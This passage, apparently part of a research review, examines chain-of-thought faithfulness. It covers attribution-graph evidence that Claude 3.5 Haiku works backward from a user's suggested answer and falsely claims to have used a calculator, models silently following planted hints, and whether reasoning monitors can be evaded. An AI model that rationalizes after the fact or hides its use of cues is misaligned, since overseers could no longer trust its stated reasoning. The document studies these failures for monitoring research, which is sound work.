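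The method leaves attention alone and treats the attention weights from the original run as fixed numbers. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, suppose three features feed into one that promotes the token "8". With activations of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1, they contribute 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4. The total is 1.2, and the feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

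In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts. For each prompt, the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features miss, so that the stand-in's output matches the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behavior the graph explains. Tens of thousands of edges can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand to get a readable diagram.

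A stand-in model may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the real model's. Lindsey and colleagues check for this by *inhibition*, pushing a group of features in the real model below zero and measuring what changes. Part of the check is circular because the technique fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, so changes before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct effects. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

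### Working back from 4

The problem is to compute 5 times the cosine of 23423, and the user reports getting 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't compute this cosine, at least not directly. It writes 0.8 as if it had computed it, then multiplies by 5 to get 4. The text doesn't look wrong, because the cosine in radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8 at one decimal place.

In the graph for the 8 in "0.8", features for the user's 4 and features for 5 lead to a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which leads to features that promote the token "8". The features for 5 draw on the problem itself and on the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written when it picked the number to multiply.

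Inhibiting any group of features in this chain weakened the groups after it. When the researchers inhibited the "4 / 5 → 0.8" features or the features that promote "8", responses beginning with 8 became less likely. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

In another test, which used no stand-in, the researchers changed the number the user suggested, and the model's chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. For instance, reaching a suggested answer of 3 requires a cosine of 0.6. A cosine of 0.8 is close to the true value, so a rough estimate could have produced it, but a rough estimate would not change with the user's suggestion.

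The model did not work backward when it could do the calculation. When it was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it finding the root of 64 internally. It kept giving the correct answer whatever number the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. When it had to find the same cosine without a suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, and the model was apparently guessing. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out some computation that the method misses, such as favoring digits that are common in cosines.

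The evidence comes from only two problems, but the cue had more influence where the model could not reliably derive the answer. The same was true of Tulu-3-8B on arithmetic and knowledge questions.

### A hidden step with a written result

The model divides 4 by 5 within a forward pass and never writes the division down. This forward pass takes the 4 from the user's remark, much as a copying head would take a letter from a cue. But it occurs in the middle of the reasoning, and the model writes down the result, 0.8, and uses it in the next step. Five times 0.8 is 4, so anyone who accepts the 0.8 has to accept the answer. The cue therefore acts through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it. The text misleads the reader by implying a different source for the 0.8.

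If someone deleted the user's remark and kept the text up to "0.8", the model would presumably still answer 4. Changing the 0.8 to 0.6 and leaving the remark in place would show how much the final answer depends on the written number. The graph doesn't show this because it traces how the model produced the 8 in "0.8", not the final 4. The model could produce that 4 by multiplying, copying the user's number, or both.

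Unlike the nudged reasoning in *Thought Branches*, this is a clear case of post-hoc rationalization, and one number does nearly all the work.

The model also writes toward a chosen ending without any cue. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for that word at the line break before the second line. Altering these features changed the final word only when they did so at the line break. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Zaman and Srivastava report a possibly related result in small open models, where words from the cue appeared in the inner layers at the very start of the reasoning. They suggest that the cue may shape the structure of the explanation from the start, but their method can't show that it does.

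### Other paths to the same token

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They described the cosine problem as somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about what they would find. The case shows that a model can work backward from a cue, but not how often this happens.

Most graphs also contain several paths to the same output. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer Sacramento, so the path through Texas does affect the answer. A cue could likewise affect one token through several paths, some of which may be too weak to survive pruning or may be hidden in error nodes.

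A weak path can still decide the output. A model trained to exploit known biases in a scoring system gave "Chocolate" as the best ingredient for soup. The features for those biases contributed less to this answer than other paths did, but inhibiting them changed it to "vegetables". When the alternatives are close, a small contribution is enough to change the answer, so the size of an edge doesn't measure how much the answer depends on it.

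Lindsey and colleagues suggest that unfaithful reasoning might leave a recognizable pattern in attribution graphs, which a classifier could detect. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each reasoning step. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduced the computation this takes by tracing only selected tokens in each sentence. Their detector compares the graphs with the hidden states of the written sentences and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. On four datasets, it correctly classified 69% to 78% of texts from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that read only the text.

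However, people assigned the labels by applying criteria to observable signs, and nobody had independently established what caused each answer. The detector may have learned to predict human judgments of the text. In the cosine example, a person who saw only the reasoning would have had little reason to label it unfaithful.

### Why the model attends to the suggestion

Because the method fixes the attention weights, the cosine graph can't show why the model used the user's number in the first place. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover part of this gap. A head's attention score, the match between query and key before normalization, depends on the hidden states at both positions. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

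$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W v_j + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the reading position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of feature $j$ at the other position, and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. The remaining terms cover fixed biases and the parts of the activations that the features don't capture. When a term is large, its pair of features drew the head's attention to the other position. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head.

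The researchers applied this method to the question about the end of the Second World War, which the model answers with option B. Certain attention heads attended to B because "correct answer" features were active on its tokens. When the researchers weakened these features on B and added them to another option, the model's choice changed. They could not fully trace how the features had become active on B, because error nodes hid much of the input.

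A cue might activate "correct answer" features on the option it names. That would fit the persuasion experiments, where the passage affected the answer through the option tokens. But Kamath and colleagues did not test a cue or return to the cosine problem.

Another of their examples may help explain why the suggestion worked for the cosine and not for the square root. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, some attention heads responded when the stated numbers were consistent and others when they were inconsistent. The model didn't seem to compute the sum and compare it with 23. A model with such heads can reject many wrong suggestions without solving the problem, but it probably has no similar check for the cosine of 23423. This is speculation, but tracing the same heads while the user suggests right and wrong results could test it.

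The extended method explains the attention score at one position but not how positions compete, which also determines the final attention weights. Attention heads can also compensate for one another. To stop the model from repeating a name, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to split attention scores into interpretable parts.

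*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate toward it, an effect similar to that of the user's 4. Its graphs connect whole network components instead of features. In Qwen models, the middle and late layers contributed most to the effect, while in Llama models the contribution came earlier and dropped sharply after the midpoint. Within each model, the contributions were spread across layers in almost the same way for high and low numbers. The path may therefore be stable within a model, but a path found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not exist in other models.

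### Tracing influence through the reasoning

Each of these graphs explains one token, and a chain of thought has hundreds or thousands. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) connects them using tokens instead of internal features as the nodes. If $D_{j \to t}$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $t$, the total influence of a prompt token $i$ is

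$$T_{i \to t} = D_{i \to t} + \sum_{j} D_{j \to t}\, T_{i \to j}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens that the model generated before $t$. Suppose that in the cosine example the user's 4 has a direct influence of 0.1 on the final 4 and 0.5 on the written 0.8, and that the 0.8 has an influence of 0.6 on the final 4. The total is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, three quarters of it through the text. Methods that score only the last step would report 0.1 and make the cue look unimportant.

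This nearly separates the direct route from the text route for a single response, but it would not isolate the hidden-state route if the direct scores hold only the later words fixed.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied those states with an actual cue. They gave two reasoning models stories of personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. The cue was a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong. With the cue, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. The remark was right about some stories, so these drops probably understate how many answers it changed. Gemma acknowledged the remark in 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113 of 500, according to a keyword-assisted search.

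The researchers kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position with and without the remark. An attribution method then pointed to the positions that mattered most for the difference. These were often the words of the question, which followed the remark in the prompt, and "filler" tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. To test this, Im and colleagues patched the original models' activations at these positions and measured how much of the difference disappeared:

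| Positions patched | Model | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Gemma | 11.4% |
| Question | DeepSeek | 11.3% |
| Both | Gemma | 16.2% |
| Both | DeepSeek | 19.3% |

Patching the same number of random positions removed less of the difference, by factors of about 2.3 to 8.1. The result for Gemma's filler tokens is evidence that hidden states in the reasoning can carry a cue while the words stay the same, as the hidden-state route requires. But the measure covers every token of the response, of which the final answer is a small part. Some of the effect was on wording, such as whether the model described the author as feeling "guilt" or being "suspicious". A cue could pass through the hidden state at a line break, change a later word and affect the answer through that word. More than four fifths of the difference remained after patching, so most of the cue's effect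 must also have had other paths through the network.

Asking the model which words influenced it is a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed single words from the context to find those whose removal changed the most likely next word. They then asked the same model whether removing each of these words would make a difference. It wrongly answered no for 11% to 80% of the words, depending on the model and dataset. The words were incidental, not planted cues, and many of the changes were probably trivial. In one example, removing "and" made "significant" slightly more likely than "complete".

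Attribution can also change how a model explains itself. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, collected 1,000 MMLU questions for each kind of cue on which a model had switched to the cued option, then asked the model for its reasons. They scored how much each token of the question had contributed to the answer, by a method that passes the output's score back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. While the model wrote its explanation, they added a multiple of these scores to its attention weights in three middle layers. The table gives the share of explanations that credited the cue, according to a judge model:

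| Cue | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen-2.5-7B, before | Qwen-2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 36.1% | 47.7% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 29.6% |
| Metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 17.3% |

In a separate comparison, when an opinion in the prompt had caused Llama to switch its answer, Llama credited the source in 21.2% of cases if it was a Stanford professor, but in only 2.3% if it was a taxi driver. With the added attention, these rates rose to 43.8% and 13.0%.

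The cue had changed the answer in every test case, so the higher rates don't establish that the explanations became more accurate. Extra attention to a cue might make a model mention it even when it had no effect. Running the same procedure on answers the cue didn't change would show whether that happens. The models also explained themselves only after answering, and the scores covered only the question, so the experiment doesn't compare the cue's influence with that of a chain of thought.

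## Tasks that cannot be solved without written reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt named the cued answer, so the model could have given it without writing anything first. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that a cue can bypass the written reasoning only in tasks like these, which a model could answer without reasoning.

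A calculation too long for one forward pass has to go through written tokens, where someone can read it. This follows from the depth limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues made precise. AI developers already rely on this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't.

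Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept the argument but note that the depth limit guarantees only that some of the relevant reasoning appears in the text, not all of it. For example, a model may need a page of text to work out a difficult diagnosis but only one forward pass to take the patient's age into account.

### Cues that the model has to decode

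The argument is strongest when the model has to work out which answer the cue points to. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on the eleven models that had followed a wrong answer in a metadata tag. They replaced the answer in the tag with a rule such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, starting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, which points to option C.

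When GPT-5.5 had to decode a rule, it silently chose the cued option only 5 percentage points more often than it chose that option without a cue, compared with 38 points more often with the plain tag. For most other models, the difference was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the rule often but almost always wrote out the decoding. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest remaining difference, 17 points, though on a different kind of rule from the others.

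This fits the argument, but another explanation is that a model may be less likely to use a planted answer, even if it can, once it has spelled out where the answer comes from. The experiment can't distinguish this from inability.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that the need for reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. They gave the models rules that involved multiplying two large numbers and taking the remainder after division by 4. Most models needed written reasoning for this, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. The remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, which makes the task easier than it looks.

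Even models that could decode a rule without writing out their reasoning mostly decoded it in writing. For every combination of model and kind of rule, models followed the rule without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. Korbak and colleagues call this a *propensity* to think out loud, rather than a necessity. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training reinforces this propensity and warn that training against a monitor could remove it.

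*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, describes a larger test of the same idea. The test used 131 clues to the answers of math problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts. One clue gives the answer as the length of a line of Latin text plus 4,002. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor acknowledged using one.

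That is a lower standard than acknowledging the cue. A model could attribute the numbers to a dream, do the arithmetic, and still pass, because it shows the steps. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The researchers also needed an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models use the clues openly more often.

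The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions models can answer this accurately without written reasoning has doubled about every year since 2019. On software tasks with written reasoning, the task length has doubled about twice as fast. Redwood Research, which published the study on its blog, attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

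### Four levels of necessity

In all these experiments, decoding the cue was the hard part. Bürger and colleagues studied the case that Korbak and colleagues left open, where the task is hard but the cue may be easy to process. They argue that "necessary" is too coarse a category, because a model may need written reasoning to reach its answer but not to take a particular piece of information into account.

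They call such a piece of information an *attribute*. It can be a cue or a fact about a patient, and the monitor's job is to tell whether it influenced the answer. They define four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it:

| Level | What the written reasoning is needed for | Example: a medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could diagnose the patient immediately |
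| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert lab values into familiar units, but can then add the patient's age in a single forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the attribute | The patient's age slightly biases the reasoning throughout, so the model can't add its influence separately |
| 3.m | Spending at least *m* consecutive forward passes mainly on the attribute | The model has to work out step by step what the patient's age implies |

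At Level 1, an attribute such as the patient's age can still affect the answer directly. The model needs the text to interpret the lab values, but at the answer position it can read the age from the prompt. At Level 2, the attribute has to affect the answer through the reasoning, though perhaps without any sentence mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to reveal the influence only at Level 3.m with a large *m*, and the experiments by Emmons and colleagues probably belong there. Even at that level, a model could in principle write unrelated words while it processed the attribute.

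### A score for unmentioned influence

To measure silence at these levels, the researchers compare how often an attribute influences the answer with how often the reasoning credits it. Let $p_{xt}$ be the probability of a chosen target answer, such as the correct diagnosis. The first index is 1 if the prompt contains the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the model reasons before answering and 0 if it answers immediately. The measure $R$ from the paired test then becomes

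$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

Epidemiologists call this the *excess fraction*. It is a lower bound on the share of target answers that the attribute influenced, on the same assumption as before. If $a$ is the share of texts behind those answers that use the attribute in their reasoning, the monitorability score is

$$M = \min\left(1,\; \frac{a}{R}\right)$$

A score below 1 means that the texts cite the attribute as a reason less often than it must have affected the answer. The researchers calculate the score only if the attribute raises the probability of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points. For a stricter version, which tests Level 1, they also require $p_{10} < 0.01$, meaning that the model gives the target answer a probability below 1% when it is given the attribute but can't reason.

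Suppose a model with written reasoning diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of runs when the prompt states the patient's sex, and in 40% when it doesn't. $R$ is then 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the written reasoning uses the patient's sex in 3% of the correct runs, $M$ is 0.03/0.2, or 0.15. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of only 0.4% without reasoning, the stricter score is also 0.15.

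$R$ can be far below the true rate of influence. If a model always relies on one lab value and is always right, but could have reached the diagnosis from other evidence half the time, $R$ is 0.5 even though the lab value influenced every answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines the target more narrowly, as answers that would not have occurred without the attribute, which excludes cases where the attribute changed the reasoning but not the answer.

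Rerunning a prompt with the same random seed but without the attribute can't identify which individual answers the attribute influenced. Even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter an early word, which can change the rest of the text and, by chance, the answer.

A perfect score is also weak evidence that the reasoning is informative, so low scores are more useful. A model that claimed to have used every attribute would always score 1, and the method cannot reliably identify attributes that had no influence.

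### Silent influence on difficult diagnoses

Bürger and colleagues tested two Qwen-3 models and two Gemma-4 models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | What the model has to choose | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid Disease | One of 10 thyroid diagnoses | 22 patient details and lab values |
| DDXPlus Medical | One of 48 illnesses, for simulated patients | Age, sex and each answer in an interview |
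| Olympic Athletes | An athlete's sport, from 14 options | 8 details, such as height and host city |
| Hinted MCQA | An answer to an MMLU question | A cue, such as "I like B out of all the options" |

The target was the correct answer on the first three datasets and the cued option on the last. The researchers removed an attribute by deleting the sentence that contained it.

They sampled 1,000 chains of thought per condition to decide which cases passed the 8-point threshold, and another 1,000 to calculate the scores. Using the same samples for both would have favored cases where the effect looked large by chance, which would inflate $R$ and make the reasoning look less informative than it was. To exclude effects specific to single prompts, they also required an attribute to pass the threshold on more than five cases with the same correct answer.

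A judge model then labeled each attribute as not mentioned, mentioned or influential. Only "influential" counted as using the attribute, because models often begin by restating the whole patient description. A text that opens with "The patient is a 61-year-old male" has mentioned age and sex but hasn't used them yet. The judge agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. For each low score, the researchers also checked ten texts that the judge had labeled as not using the attribute, and agreed with every label.

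The main results are for Qwen3-8B. On Thyroid Disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone also prescribed as a drug) influenced at least 24%. These percentages cover only patient cases where the attribute passed the threshold, so the shares among all patients are probably lower. The written reasoning almost never used either attribute, so both scores were close to zero. On DDXPlus Medical, the scores for sex and age were also well below 1.

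These findings contradict the simple form of the necessity argument. The model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately, so it had probably not chosen that diagnosis before it started writing. But it may have settled on the diagnosis after a few sentences and used the rest to justify it, so the 1% condition doesn't establish that the model needed the whole text.

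Bürger and colleagues explicitly assume that an attribute with a consistent effect of more than a few points is a key factor in the answer, which a good explanation should name. How serious the omissions are depends on this assumption. An attribute could instead have its effect by repeatedly tipping close decisions. This is plausible for the thyroxine query. In the example prompts, the line reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use" and directly follows a statement that the patient is not taking thyroxine. A doctor would learn little from it, and part of its effect may come from the wording. Deleting a sentence with no medical content would show how much wording alone affects the answer.

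### Freezing the reasoning and its hidden states

The model might still have added the patient's sex at the answer position after working through the lab values in writing. To test this, Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect while holding both the words and their hidden states fixed, whereas Zaman and Srivastava had fixed only the words.

They started with reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written without the attribute. At 20 evenly spaced points, they cut the reasoning off, added "The final answer is:" and read off the probability of each diagnosis. They then found the earliest point after which the most likely diagnosis no longer changed. Testing the attribute at the end would leave it little chance to change the diagnosis, because the last sentences usually state the answer, while near the beginning the model would not yet have done enough of the reasoning.

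At the chosen point, they put the attribute back into the prompt but kept the reasoning's keys and values from the run without it. The network recomputed only the last token before the answer, so the attribute could change the diagnosis only through that single forward pass. In the earlier notation, this is $f(x', g(x, c))$, which isolates the direct route.

The researchers renumbered the token positions so that deleting a sentence did not shift the position of the reasoning. They also ran both prompts at the same length, because they found that the hardware rounds numbers differently for short and long texts. This alone could move a probability by about 0.1, which is enough to hide an effect of a few points.

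In a second version, they fixed only the words and let the network recompute the hidden states with the attribute in view. The table shows each result as a share of the attribute's total effect:

| Attribute | Patient cases | Words and hidden states fixed | Only words fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | 13 | 7% | 8% |
| Query on thyroxine | 14 | 14% | 22% |

The direct route therefore accounts for only a small part of either effect at this point in the reasoning. Most of the influence depends on the reasoning computation, so these cases are at Level 2.

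The difference between the last two columns roughly measures the effect of the hidden-state route, about 1 percentage point for the patient's sex and 8 points for the thyroxine query. Some of those 8 points may have come through the words "The final answer is:", because the first version also froze the hidden states of those words, except at the last token. More than three quarters of each effect appeared only when the model could also write different words, as one would expect if most of the influence passed through the text.

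The choice of test point may make the direct route look too weak. In individual texts, the probability of the correct diagnosis mostly rose in one jump, but the test points were a twentieth of the text apart. In a 1,000-token text, the model could write up to 50 tokens between the jump and the next test point, enough to state a diagnosis and make it much more probable than the alternatives. The attribute might have acted directly in the forward pass where the model first named the diagnosis, and the test would count that as influence through the reasoning. Placing test points closer together around the jump would help to settle this.

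The sample is also narrow. All 27 combinations of patient and attribute involve one diagnosis, compensated hypothyroidism, and one model with 8 billion parameters. Each combination has 1,000 reasoning texts, so the averages are unlikely to be sampling noise, but other diagnoses could give different results.

### How a patient's sex could change the words

Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the model doesn't mention the attribute in its written reasoning. The attribute may slightly bias the reasoning toward one diagnosis. The model may use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women. Or the model may reason about it internally and leave that reasoning out of the text. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

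Two of the published texts show what implicit use might look like. Both concern a 61-year-old patient with a raised level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a total thyroxine level of 114. When the description says the patient is male, the model gives a normal thyroxine range of about 65 to 185 and correctly diagnoses compensated hypothyroidism, in which TSH is high but thyroxine is still normal. When the patient's sex is left out, the model calls the same thyroxine level "a bit low" and diagnoses primary hypothyroidism, in which thyroxine has fallen.

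In the full version, the model mentions that the patient is male only in its opening summary. A reader would attribute the diagnosis to the thyroxine level and see no sign that the patient's sex may have affected how the model judged that level. But these are single samples, and the model also called the value "a bit low" in a text where only the patient's age was missing. The samples illustrate a possible mechanism but don't show that it caused the measured effect.

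### Cues that name the answer

The cue "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" contains a letter that an attention head can copy at the answer position. The word "male" contains no diagnosis to copy, so a patient's sex has to affect how the model judges the evidence, which happens while it writes its reasoning. The small direct effects on Thyroid Disease are therefore compatible with the large ones that Zaman and Srivastava found for metadata.

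The patient's sex can also be valid medical evidence, and the target in these experiments was the correct diagnosis. A model that used it without saying so may have had a good medical reason and explained its answer badly, whereas a model that silently follows a cue leaves out a bad reason for its answer.

A cue that names the answer can remove the need for reasoning. METR gave models three common kinds of cue by themselves: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag and a grading function that accepts only one answer. Every model immediately identified the indicated answer with a probability of at least 99%. METR's math problems were too hard for the models even with reasoning, but a model that sees such a cue can answer without solving the problem. Whether a task needs written reasoning therefore depends on the whole prompt, and making exam questions harder won't force a model to write about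 a cue that gives the answer away.

Bürger and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on the cued MMLU questions fit this. The ordinary score was below 1, as in earlier studies. The stricter score was undefined because the model didn't need reasoning to give the cued answer. It gave that answer much less often when it reasoned first.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that reasoning weakened the effect of a cue in three of four published checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B. The cue was a wrong answer in a metadata tag. After supervised fine-tuning, the tag raised the rate of the cued answer by 30 points without reasoning and by 19 points with it. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, the increases were 19 and 7 points. The exception was the checkpoint after preference training, where the increases were 9 points without reasoning and 11 with it. When this checkpoint followed the tag, it tended to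 argue for the cued answer and present it as its own conclusion.

But for two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, the stricter score on the cued questions was defined and below 1. On more than five questions, each model gave the cued answer a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately, even with the cue in the prompt, but chose it considerably more often after reasoning than it would have without the cue. Bürger and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because it means a model doesn't always have the cued answer ready before writing an argument for it.

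The direct route could have produced the switch on these questions, even though they look like good candidates for the text route. When the model answers immediately, C's lead over B may be too large for a copied B to change the answer. Written reasoning that raises doubts about C could reduce that lead enough for the same copied letter to change the final answer. The switch would then require written reasoning, even though the cue had not influenced that reasoning. The frozen-state test could distinguish the two routes, but Bürger and colleagues ran it only on the thyroid cases.
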